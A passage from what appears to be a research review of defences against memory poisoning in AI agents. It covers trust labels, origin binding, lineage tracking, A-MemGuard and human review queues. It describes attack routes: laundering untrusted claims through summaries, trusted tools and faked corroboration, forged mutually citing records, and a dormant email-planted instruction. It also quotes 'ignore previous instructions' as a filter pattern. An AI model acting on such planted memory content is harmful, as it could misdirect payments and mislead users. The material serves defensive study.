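The cap's effect also depends on when the software applies it. Zep warns that filtering after a search is weaker than filtering before it, because the unwanted content has already filled the list of candidates. Aegis fetches a limited number of candidates and then reorders them. If false entries filled that list, a cap of three would leave the agent with three false entries and nothing else. Two separate searches would avoid this, one for the 12 best trusted entries and one for the 3 best untrusted ones.

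No published work seems to have tested such a cap. The nearest test is in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), which examined a reordering method that favours documents unlike those already chosen. This limits near-copies in much the same way as a cap would. When poisoned documents repeated the whole query, exposure to them stayed at 100% on one collection and 91% on another despite the reordering, presumably because one poisoned document is enough and the first document chosen has nothing to be compared with.

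The same study tried rejecting any document that contained nearly all of the query's words. This removed the poison completely, but the rule suited that attack. When the poison used only four of the query's words, exposure was 78% on one collection and 22% on the other. The rule also halved the quality of ordinary search results on one collection, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1, because relevant documents often repeat the query's words too.

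A different approach is to look for signs that several retrieved entries belong together. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, and their defence examines it across the whole retrieved batch. In Karunanidhi's test, this might have revealed that the three entries closest to the question all came through an untrusted channel. Three legitimate emails about the same meeting would look much the same, so this signal is probably a better reason to hold entries for review than to delete them.

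Caps and weights also depend on the label staying with the content, and software that summarises or indexes an entry can separate the two. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that allowed only registered documents to be used in answers about building rules. The filter was the most effective layer of the defence, but it can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, which is what users of such a system most need. When it blocked a genuine but unregistered amendment, the answers were no worse. The software had already copied the amendment's wording into its index of entities and relationships, and that wording reached the model in 14 of 16 cases. A poisoned document could get past the filter the same way, and a cap that counted only labelled entries would miss it too.

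## How trust labels are lost or faked, and what may raise them: the origin-binding proposal

An outsider's claim can lose its trust label when software summarises it, copies it or merges it with others. An attacker who causes this on purpose is laundering the claim.

### Three ways to launder one claim

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three laundering routes. The forged email that gives the paper supplier's account as ending in 9082 could take any of them.

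The agent itself may obscure where the claim came from by summarising it. When the mail agent reduces the email to a one-line note of the account number, software that labels entries by their writer will label the note as the agent's own.

A trusted tool may repeat the claim. Suppose the payment agent uses the company's document search to look up the supplier's bank details. The company trusts the search tool, but the tool also indexes the mailbox, so it returns the number from the email. The number now arrives on a trusted channel, although the tool only copied it.

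The attacker may also fake corroboration by sending the number three times, posing as the supplier, its accounts department and its bank. Software that counts agreeing entries finds three for 9082 and one for the old bank account, 4417. Zep points out that ten messages from one account are still one source, but here the messages come from three accounts, and the software may be unable to tell that one person runs them all.

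Summarizing memories can make a claim seem more trustworthy even when nobody is attacking. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that consolidation turned hearsay into settled facts, and that the error affected later decisions on all five models tested. The agents responded to how confident the wording was rather than to the claim's source. They also ignored a tag that marked a memory as doubtful, so showing the model each entry's source may not be enough.

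*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) sets out a test for summarisers. Every stored version of a claim must keep its attribution or doubt, as in "An email says the supplier has changed banks". A summariser fails if even one version states the claim as the user's own fact, decision or rule.

### What Louck proved

Louck proposes that the monitor, the software controlling the memory, should record each entry's origin when the entry is written. Anything derived from an untrusted entry keeps the untrusted origin, however harmless the new wording looks. The agent can still read such entries, but it can't use them to justify a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data out.

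In words, the theorem has three parts:

- An attacker can get past any check that relies on an entry's wording, or on a link to its source that rewriting can break.
- If the monitor doesn't record origins at writing, some attack succeeds.
- If it does, and an untrusted claim gains authority only when two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves the specific action, no attack in the model succeeds.

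The software has to record the origin when it writes a memory because it can still identify the channel the content came through. Later it has only the text and the links, and laundering may have changed both.

In notation, let *D*(*x*) be the authority that a defence *D* gives to entry *x*, on a scale where untrusted < agent < trusted. Let *t* be any series of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and *t*,

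*D*(*t*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

A malleable defence gives the laundered note more authority than the original email. Under a non-malleable one, laundering never raises authority.

Louck checked the theorem with a model checker, a program that works through every state a formal model can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. For the first part, the checker found a three-step attack: store an untrusted entry, paraphrase it, act on it. For the third, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states. Louck extended that result to memories of any size by showing that no single step can break the security rule. The checker confirmed this for the small model, but Louck argued by hand that size makes no difference.

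The guarantee assumes that the monitor labels every entry correctly and that an attacker can't impersonate a trusted tool or the user. Karunanidhi accepts that Louck's objection applies to Aegis, because the Aegis tests also assumed that an attacker couldn't raise an entry's label.

The first part of the theorem is close to true by definition. In the theorem's model, paraphrasing changes an entry's text and its links, so a check that uses only those two things can be fooled. Origin binding succeeds because it uses a field that paraphrasing can't change. In practice, it is hard to keep that field correct when a language model writes a note from twenty sources, and the proof doesn't cover this. Louck says a real deployment would need to track individual values through the language model's work, and that an agent could still piece together an account number from several fragments without the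 monitor detecting it.

Origin binding is a kind of lineage tracking, because the monitor must know what each note came from. Louck's result is evidence only against lineage tracking that an attacker can break.

### What the tests measured

Louck compared five defences on eight models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Defence | Direct attacks that worked | Laundered attacks that worked | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated legitimate actions allowed without asking the user |
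|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content trust score | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Tracking within one session only | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Origin binding | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The content score stopped every direct attack but made no difference to laundered ones. Lineage resisted faked corroboration, so its 47% average attack success rate comes from the other two routes, where about 70% of attacks worked. Origin binding blocked all 192 attempts.

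Louck wrote the competing defences, and some are weak. For example, the content score accepts a value if any supporting entry looks harmless or if two entries agree on it. Louck says this rule is modelled on *SuperLocalMemory*, but that system scores the agents that write entries.

The design should produce zero successful attacks if the labels are right, because the monitor then refuses every payment to an unconfirmed outside account, whatever the language model decides. Tests in which the labels could have been lost or wrong are more informative. Louck ran the monitor on top of Mem0, which rewrites content before storing it. Without the monitor, 50% of 96 attack runs succeeded, and with it none did. The monitor allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions as the undefended agent. Louck also recreated Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants a dormant instruction by email. It succeeded 78% of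 the time both without a defence and with the lineage defence, and never with origin binding.

The design's drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that every legitimate action that relied on an unconfirmed outside claim needed the user's approval. Louck hasn't measured how often this would happen in a real office. In a separate test, the agent completed 96% of its tasks with the full design, but only 77% when no outside claim could gain authority.

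Origin binding doesn't protect ordinary answers. If the bookkeeper asks for the supplier's account number, the agent may tell her 9082 from an untrusted memory. If she then types that number into a payment request, it counts as coming from the user, and the monitor lets the payment through. Louck's design shows the origin of untrusted memories used in answers, which helps if she reads it.

### The lowest-trust rule and its cost

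The simplest way to label a derived entry is to give it the lowest trust found among its sources:

trust(new entry) = min(trust(source 1), trust(source 2), …)

The mail agent's note about account 9082 would then be as untrusted as the email, and so would a summary of the whole week's work that mentions the email in one line. If 5% of incoming items are untrusted and each summary draws on 20 items picked at random, 64% of summaries would have at least one untrusted source (1 − 0.95²⁰). The share would be even higher for summaries of those summaries, because the rule can only lower trust.

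How much this matters depends on what the label controls. With the raised trust weight in Aegis, a low label could hide an entry altogether, so most summaries might disappear. Louck's monitor leaves summaries readable and blocks only actions that depend on an untrusted value. Under Zep's access rules, an agent restricted to customer-database records can't read a fact drawn from both the database and a web page, but other agents can.

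*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) is designed to label fewer entries as untrusted. The system estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly each source influenced a new entry, and ignores sources at or below a threshold. The new entry takes the lowest trust of the remaining sources. If the email had an influence of 0.1 on the weekly summary and the threshold is 0.3, the summary keeps its trusted label.

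That would be right if the email contributed only a passing remark. But the estimate measures the email's influence on the whole entry, so it could also be low if the email supplied an account number, which is one line of a long summary and the only line the attacker needs to control.

Influence can also fade over a chain of summaries. In one scripted test by Ouyang and Hou, it started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step. By the fifth summary it was 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, below a threshold of 0.3. When no source passes the threshold, their system labels the entry as trusted. They acknowledge that an attacker who could manipulate the influence estimates might exploit this. They say a cautious operator can make "untrusted" the default, but that this leads to more false alarms.

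The system also has a stricter setting that counts everything in the model's context as a full source. This closes the gap but makes the system less useful, as the lowest-trust rule did. To recover some of that usefulness, the system applies separate rules to each detail of an action. For example, an outside message may suggest that a bill is due, but only a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user can supply the recipient. If the agent proposes 9082 and a trusted bill gives 4417, the software can substitute 4417 and continue. This keeps the money from a forger, but if the supplier really has changed banks, the payment goes to the old account.

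Ouyang and Hou tested the system on six banking tasks, using a deliberately vulnerable agent. All six attacks worked without a defence and none worked with the system in place, but six tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### What counts as independent corroboration

Louck counts two confirmations as independent only if they come from parties that have separate identities, are administered separately, and don't draw on the same data. A company's own supplier register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

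Louck tested these conditions by letting the attacker take over trusted parties. When two confirmations were required, one compromised party was never enough. When two compromised parties shared a provider, 67% of attacks got past a monitor that only counted confirmations, but none got past a monitor that checked for the shared provider. When the two compromised parties were independent, 67% of attacks succeeded against either monitor. Requiring a third confirmation stopped these attacks. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments or changes to permissions.

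Such confirmations may be hard to get, as in the paper supplier's case. The company's register, if up to date, lists 4417 until somebody changes it, so it can't confirm a genuine new number. Two trusted sources are most likely to agree on something that has been true for a while, and a change of bank details is new. The bookkeeper would usually have to decide.

Asking several language models doesn't provide independent confirmation either if they all read the same evidence. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gave uniformly poisoned documents to three models from different vendors. Their agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time.

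### A-MemGuard and agreement between memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for corroboration within the agent's own memory. In the paper's example, a stored rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails seems sensible on its own. But when a phishing email arrives, the rule leads the agent to favour the attacker's message, while most related memories lead to a different conclusion.

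A-MemGuard retrieves several memories for each request and prompts the model to reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, compares the chains, and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It stores the rejected chains as "lessons" in a second memory and checks later plans against them.

Wei and colleagues say the method cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure matches the retrieval stage of their hospital-records test, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The end-to-end success rate fell less.

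| Test | Attack success without a defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, four set-ups | 100% | 6–36% |
| General questions, four set-ups | 28–54% | 18–43% |
| MINJA-style attack on exam questions, two models | 66–67% | 23–26% |

Accuracy on harmless hospital questions fell in three of the four set-ups, by up to 11.7 percentage points. The method also needs many related memories. In one set-up, 42% of attacks succeeded when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight.

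A later test found a much higher false-positive rate. *MAFIA* (2026) ran A-MemGuard's published checker with GPT-5.4-mini on hospital records. The checker flagged 72–81% of the poisoned records each time they were retrieved, but also 41–48% of the harmless ones.

In A-MemGuard, Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is sound, but an attacker who can write to it often enough may be able to change that. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) defeated A-MemGuard by planting forged records that cited one another, until the forgeries became the consensus.

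The method also seems poorly suited to plain facts. A rule about urgent emails produces reasoning that can be compared with other reasoning, but an account number produces very little. If the memory holds 4417 from January and 9082 from June, the two disagree and neither is the outlier. If it holds only one, there is nothing to compare. The version of A-MemGuard adapted for *MemForm* skips the check when there is a single record.

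Zhang and Li ran into related problems with a gate that checked new facts against stored ones. It admitted some false facts because they were compatible with the memory. It also gave a score of 0 to the true statement that a man called Calvin went to a car show, because the memory mentioned this only inside a longer sentence about something else.

*SMSR* (2026) reports a better result on facts about a fictional company, where 3.8% of attacks succeeded against an A-MemGuard-style check. But this check compared the agent's answer with the one the model would give without its memory, and used the memory-free answer if they differed. Without memory, the model wouldn't know a company's genuine policies either, so the check would probably discard answers based on them too.

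### Copilot's check against the code

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, checks a memory against the code it describes. GitHub (2026) explains that each memory consists of a subject, a fact, a reason for keeping it and citations to specific lines of code. One example records that the version number must match in three files and cites the line where it appears in each.

Before using a memory, the agent is supposed to open the cited lines. If they contradict the memory or don't exist, its instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. If they support the memory and it proves useful, the agent can store it again with a new date. Memories otherwise expire after 28 days, according to GitHub (2026). This process uses no trust score, and it doesn't matter how often a claim has been repeated or how confident it sounds.

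GitHub tested this by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found and corrected them in every case, but doesn't give the number of cases. In separate trials with developers, which measured the memory's usefulness rather than its resistance to attack, the coding agent's proposed changes were accepted 90% of the time with memory and 83% without.

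The planted memories were also fairly easy to catch. A harder test would use a false memory whose citations seem to support it, such as a claim that passwords belong in a certain file, citing a line where a careless developer once put one. The check can confirm what the code does, but not whether the code should do it. The language model does the checking itself, so it could skip the step or misread the cited lines. GitHub limits the risk by creating memories only from the work of people with permission to change the code.

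Some memories can't be checked against anything. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot also stores users' preferences, and code can't show whether someone prefers short replies. But the paper supplier's number could be checked against the company's supplier register. A memory could cite the supplier's entry there instead of storing the number. The forged email could then do harm only by getting somebody to change the register.

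### What a release from quarantine should change

Suppose the bookkeeper phones the supplier, learns that the new account is genuine and releases the email from quarantine. The software could then relabel the email as trusted, or keep the existing label and record her decision separately.

Relabelling is simpler, but it makes the record false, because the content still came from an outside email. It also raises the trust level of everything else in the email. If the email adds that future changes need no phone call, that sentence would become trusted though nobody checked it. If the bookkeeper turns out to have been deceived, the memory no longer shows which entries came from that sender.

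Storing the release decision separately from the entry's origin avoids these problems. The record should include who released the entry, when, on what evidence and for which claim. The origin stays "outside email", and the software checks both fields before it lets the agent act. Zep's software already lets developers store an entry's source and review state separately and limit important searches to approved entries. In Louck's formal model, confirmation likewise sets a separate flag and leaves the origin unchanged.

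The decision also needs a limit on what it permits. Louck's user approvals cover one action, with a fixed recipient and amount, and the software can use each approval only once. If someone swaps the account number after the bookkeeper approves a payment, the approval no longer applies. Releasing an email so the agent can read it should not authorise any payment.

For a lasting change, the bookkeeper can enter 9082 in the supplier register, with a note of her phone call and a link to the email. Later payments would take the number from the register, and the email would remain an untrusted entry with a decision attached. VS Code's documentation similarly recommends that developers check a coding agent's memories against the code once they prove stable and useful, then move them into the project's reviewed documents.

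Releasing an email from the queue that AWS recommends can hide its origin. If a reviewer's role writes the released content as a new event, that event will appear to come from the reviewer. To prevent this, the software should copy the original sender, channel and date into the new event.

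## False alarms and the work they make for human reviewers

A bookkeeper can phone a supplier to check one email, but a company whose agents write thousands of memories a day may have hundreds of entries waiting for review, most of them harmless. How well the queue protects the company then depends on how often the filter raises false alarms and how well reviewers judge their two-hundredth entry of the day.

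### Four defences on harmless conversations

Most tests of memory defences count the attacks they stop. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences without any attacks. The test used the first 150 turns of five dialogues from LoCoMo, a public collection of long dialogues with questions about their content. It included 255 questions that the agent either could answer from those turns or should decline to answer. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, turned the dialogues into memories and answered each question using the ten memories closest to it. Bhowmik ran each defence on the whole set three times.

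| Defence | What it checks | Decisions | Blocked or dropped | False quarantine rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Each turn, for eight patterns such as "ignore previous instructions" | 2,250 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance check | Whether each turn came from the user | 2,250 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Each turn, which the agent's own model rates as suspicious or benign | 2,250 | 9 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
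| Retrieval filter | Each retrieved memory, which the same model decides to trust or drop | 7,650 | 169 | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The rate in the fifth column is

false quarantine rate = (decisions to block or drop) / (all decisions),

added up over all dialogues and runs. Bhowmik counts any block or drop as a quarantine, although nothing in the experiment waited for a reviewer. Nobody had planted anything in the dialogues, so every quarantine was a false alarm.

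The provenance check blocks turns that don't come from the user. LoCoMo doesn't record where its turns come from, and the software treated them all as the user's, so the check could not have blocked any of them. Its false alarm rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that provenance checks avoid false alarms. In an office, the same rule would block every email and tool result.

The anomaly detector blocked the same three turns in each of the three runs, so its nine blocks represent only 3 distinct turns out of 750. The true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 1.2%. Personal dialogue is probably also easier for such a detector than office mail, which contains many legitimate instructions.

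The retrieval filter fired more than five times as often. It judged each memory as a short line of text, without the question or the turn it came from. Its prompt also warned that some memories might be planted. The filter judged a memory again at every retrieval, so it could repeat a mistake. On average, it dropped each distrusted memory 2.4 times, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory.

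An outside annotator then read 50 of the dropped memories without knowing how they had affected the answers. Bhowmik decided the four cases the annotator was unsure about. Only two of the 50 memories contained anything that justified dropping them, and both were among those four. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question.

Even so, accuracy didn't measurably fall. It changed by +0.6 percentage points with the retrieval filter (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), so a loss of one or two points could have gone undetected. Many of the dropped memories had nothing to do with the question, and a relevant one often wasn't needed for the answer. The filter dropped a relevant memory in 26 cases, and the agent went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 3 of them. For ordinary conversation, then, a false quarantine seems to do little harm. The harm could be more serious if a payment agent lost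 a supplier's new account number, and an average over 255 questions would barely reflect such an error.

Bhowmik doesn't count the apparent 4.7-point gain in accuracy from anomaly detection as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes what the memory software extracts from later turns, so the comparison is between two different memories. Accuracy on one dialogue changed by 9 points even with the provenance check, which blocked nothing. An earlier version of the study reported that the retrieval filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but about two-thirds of that drop came from running the filter condition on a different language model. An operator who tests a filter in a single run, or changes the model at the same time, could easily misjudge the filter's effect on accuracy in the same way.

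### From a rate to a day's work

If a company's agents write 50,000 memories a day, a filter with a false quarantine rate of 0.4% would hold 200 harmless entries. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of one person's working day. This hypothetical example combines figures from different experiments, so it illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict any real company's workload.

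Suppose that 1 write in 10,000 is poisoned, or five a day. The Aegis screen that Karunanidhi tested caught 83% of indirect injections, and at that rate about four of the five reach the queue. The share of held entries that are real attacks is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of writes that are poisoned, *r* is the filter's recall and *f* is its false quarantine rate. With *p* = 0.0001, *r* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004, the result is 2%. A reviewer would read about 49 harmless entries for each hostile one. If poisoning were ten times rarer, the share would be 0.2%.

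This is the base-rate problem, and better recall hardly helps. A filter that caught every attack but had the same false quarantine rate would raise the share of quarantined writes that are real attacks from 2.0% to 2.4%. Halving the false alarms would roughly double it. The rate of 0.4% may also be optimistic for this screen, which flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained typical attack words. If all the company's writes were like those sentences, reviewers would get 1,750 false alarms a day and need 58 hours to check them.

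The arithmetic also depends on the attacks containing something a filter can detect. The same screen refused none of Karunanidhi's 360 plain false statements. If the five poisoned writes were also plain false statements, they would probably go straight into memory, and the reviewer would spend nearly seven hours on a queue with no attacks in it.

Two minutes is also a guess. According to *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigation, security analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one serious alert. At that pace, 200 entries would take 33 to 67 hours, or a working day for four to eight people. Checking a note about somebody's favourite airline takes far less time, but checking a change of bank details could easily take more if the reviewer can't reach the supplier by phone.

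*memorywire* (2026) describes a format for memory operations with an approval step. A person sees the difference between the current memory and the proposed one, and the software commits the write only if they accept it. Programmers review changes to code in the same way, and the method could work well for one person's assistant. Without any filter, though, reviewing 50,000 writes in a day at two minutes each would take about 208 people working eight hours.

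### People who approve permission prompts

The best evidence on how people handle many approval requests comes from coding agents, which request permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these commands are presumably safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't show whether users check the prompts or approve them out of habit. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits, so they evidently read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it's dangerous.

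Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring attention. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't change with session length.

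The data come from the company itself, which published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the classifier. The comparison is incomplete because the announcement doesn't include the rate at which the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Still, low personal stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

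Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that reviewers performed much better under easier conditions. Each of their 80 volunteers judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed only summary totals to go to an auditor, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The request looked harmless because the recipient was permitted and the file name was ordinary.

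| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

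Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Linking the steps probably helped too, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, both displays led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

A reviewer of memory also needs context. AWS's queue items don't have to include the stored entry that a new one contradicts, and these results suggest that leaving it out would cause mistakes.

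The two experiments imply very different levels of protection for the invented company. If the filter catches 83% of poisoned writes and reviewers refuse 75.8% of those, as with the best display, the filter and reviewers together stop 63% of poisoned writes. If reviewers refuse only 13.6%, the total falls to 11%. The volunteers had the advantage of a short session in which every second request was bad. They also refused 14.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, the company's reviewers would reject 28 of the 200 harmless entries each day along with about three real attacks, so most of the rejected entries would be harmless.

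People who are generally careful still seem to approve some actions hastily. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others. That may be because heavy users hear of more incidents, but the finding doesn't suggest that warning reviewers about poisoning will make them more attentive.

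An approval isn't good evidence that the reviewer trusts the source. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. If a memory system raised a sender's trust score whenever a reviewer released one of the sender's messages, the score would partly reflect the reviewers' fatigue.

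People may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched the prompts off or otherwise let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

How much of this applies to memory depends on who reviews the entries. An employee whose assistant interrupts her to ask whether it may remember something is in much the same position as the developer, because she has a task waiting and can click a button to dismiss the question. Someone whose job is to work through a review queue is closer to a security analyst, because she has no other task waiting.

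### Security alerts and quarantined email

Companies with large networks employ analysts in security operations centres to check alerts from their detection software. Real attacks can account for a far smaller share of these alerts than the 2% in the invented queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

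Rare attacks are harder for people to find and to recognise. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier work in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails made up a smaller share of the mail. In another experiment it reviews, one group trained on a set of alarms in which 52% were real, and another trained on a set in which 12% were real. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more attacks in training caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

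This is probably the most useful comparison for a memory queue with a dedicated reviewer, because that reviewer also reads a long series of mostly harmless items. The same review describes a simulation in which knowing the particular network mattered more than general security expertise, which supports giving the supplier's email to the bookkeeper instead of a security analyst. But alerts are easier to check in one way, because an analyst can usually look for traces of an attack in other logs, while a false statement in memory may leave no trace anywhere else.

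Email quarantine is the closest match to memory quarantine in form, because software holds a message and somebody later releases it. Organisations divide the work of reviewing messages by risk. By default, Microsoft lets only administrators see messages that its filter holds as malware or high-confidence phishing. At Clemson University, which receives more than 2,600 phishing and scam attempts a month, staff and students must request the release of a high-confidence phishing message so that the security team can inspect it first. According to Check Point's *Releasing Suspected Phishing Emails from Quarantine without Admin Approval*, organisations often let recipients release messages that are less certain to be phishing themselves, to spare the help desk.

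A memory queue could copy this division, with users releasing notes about their own preferences and a second person releasing anything that affects money. None of the three sources reports how often people release a message that turns out to be hostile, so they show what organisations find workable but not how safe it is. A person who releases an email still has to read it and can become suspicious then, whereas an agent may act on a released memory months later without showing it to anyone. Wrongly quarantined memories are also harder to notice, because people often ask about an email that hasn't arrived but won't ask about a memory they didn't know the agent had.

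### What is known about reviewers of agent memory

The closest direct study is *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In this system, a coding agent proposes what to remember, and the developer can approve, edit or limit each proposal. The system also shows which memories the agent used for each piece of work and whether it followed them. Zhang and colleagues compared it with automatic memory and with a plain text file that the developer and the agent both edit. They tested 132 people, 44 for each version, over four coding sessions each.

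People using MemoSync inspected the memory 70.3 times on average and made 25.3 decisions or changes. Those using automatic memory or a text file inspected it seven to nine times and made less than one change. Yet the groups reported similar workloads and took similar amounts of time. The MemoSync users also had a more accurate idea of what the agent remembered, scoring 93.6% for content, against 87.1% with automatic memory and 76.2% with the text file.

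So people can review memory without finding it burdensome, at least when the entries concern work they are doing at the time. But the study took each person only about two hours, and 25 decisions is far fewer than 200. The study also included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether participants would have noticed a poisoned entry. In a separate trial, nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, and some asked for fewer confirmations. For example, one wanted the system to store a stated preference directly, and two didn't want to confirm which memories it would use for a simple instruction.

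*When Not to Write Memory* (2026) examines automatic approvals rather than false alarms. It had people judge 133 high-impact entries that an agent might add to memory, and most of the automatic approvals failed this review. Repeated claims in the agent's records had looked like independent support but weren't. This is a good reason to send such entries to a person, but the study assumes the human verdicts are correct and doesn't test them.

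No published study seems to have planted poisoned entries in a memory queue and measured how many the reviewers caught. Anthropic's method would suit this well. An operator could add a few known false entries to its own queue each week and count how many the reviewers release. The software would keep those entries out of the agent's memory whatever the reviewers decided. The results on training suggest that seeing realistic attacks more often might also keep reviewers alert, although nobody has tested that for memory.

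### Reviewing only entries that could do damage

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to send reviewers only the entries that could lead to a payment, a change of access or something equally serious. If 5% of the invented company's 200 held entries meet that test, the reviewer has ten to check. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 200 minutes, half the time needed to check all 200 at two minutes each.

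*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of asking for approval and similarly favors adapting the amount of checking to the risk, the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security. It also found that no product had adopted this approach as of May. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August, now comes close, although it usually blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another way instead of asking the user first.

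If the rule only selects from entries that the filter has already flagged, it misses a plausible false account number. Holding every change of payment details for review would catch it. If 50 of the 50,000 daily writes change payment details and each takes ten minutes to review, the work takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than the original queue. The company saves no time, but the reviewer spends it on entries where a mistake would be expensive and a phone call can settle the question.

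The rule's weakness is that somebody has to recognise in advance which entries are dangerous. "The supplier's new contact is Anna" looks trivial, but it becomes part of a fraud when Anna later confirms the new account. *MemPoison* includes tests of attacks split into several fragments. A defence that checks each fragment as it is written to memory can compare it with earlier ones, but not with later ones or the task they will affect. A second check when the agent is about to pay can examine all the fragments together, so a rule on writes works best with another on payments.

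### Ranking and grouping the queue

A reviewer who can't finish the queue should start with the entries most likely to be hostile. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a way of ranking security alerts by severity and context. The method raises an alert's score if the same computer or user has had many alerts in a short time, if those alerts are of different types, if the alert's type is rare, or if it doesn't recur at regular intervals. The calculation needs no language model or training data.

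Uetz and colleagues measured the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Their ranking averaged 0.92 over eight sets of alerts, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. If a memory queue with 200 false alarms could be ranked equally well, an average of 16 false alarms would come before a given real attack, compared with 56 when ranked by severity and 100 in random order.

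That condition may well not hold, because attacks on a network usually take several steps and set off several alerts, while a single forged email may set off one or none. The rarity score might still help if the email comes from an address the company has never seen, but a new client's first message would get the same boost.

Grouping saves work more directly, by letting a reviewer decide once about 30 similar entries from one sender. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules in a security operations centre, found that rules which don't limit repeated alerts cause significantly more work for analysts. The danger in a memory queue is that one decision covers entries nobody has read. An attacker who controls a colleague's mailbox could send 29 accurate notes about meetings and one false account number. The software could reduce this risk by keeping any entry that affects money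 out of the group.

When an agent retrieves a batch of memories, usually four, Deshmukh and Das's MemShield checks whether the entries share a writer, date from about the same time, and carry the same context tag, such as one for a session. It flags the batch if the combined score is higher than 95% of clean batches would get. Otherwise, an LLM judge rates how likely each entry is to be malicious, and MemShield flags the batch if the highest rating exceeds a second threshold.

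Deshmukh and Das claim a limit on false alarms, which would be valuable to anyone planning a review queue. They set the judge's threshold by split-conformal calibration. In this method, the software first runs the judge on *N* batches that are known to be clean and sets the threshold so that only a small share *α* of them exceed it. If a new clean batch comes from the same kind of traffic, then

chance of a false alarm ≤ *α* + 1/(*N* + 1).

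With *α* = 0.05 and *N* = 30, the limit on the false alarm rate is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082. This limit holds however good or bad the language model is as a judge, but a poor judge gets a threshold so high that it catches nothing, as happened with Mistral-7B.

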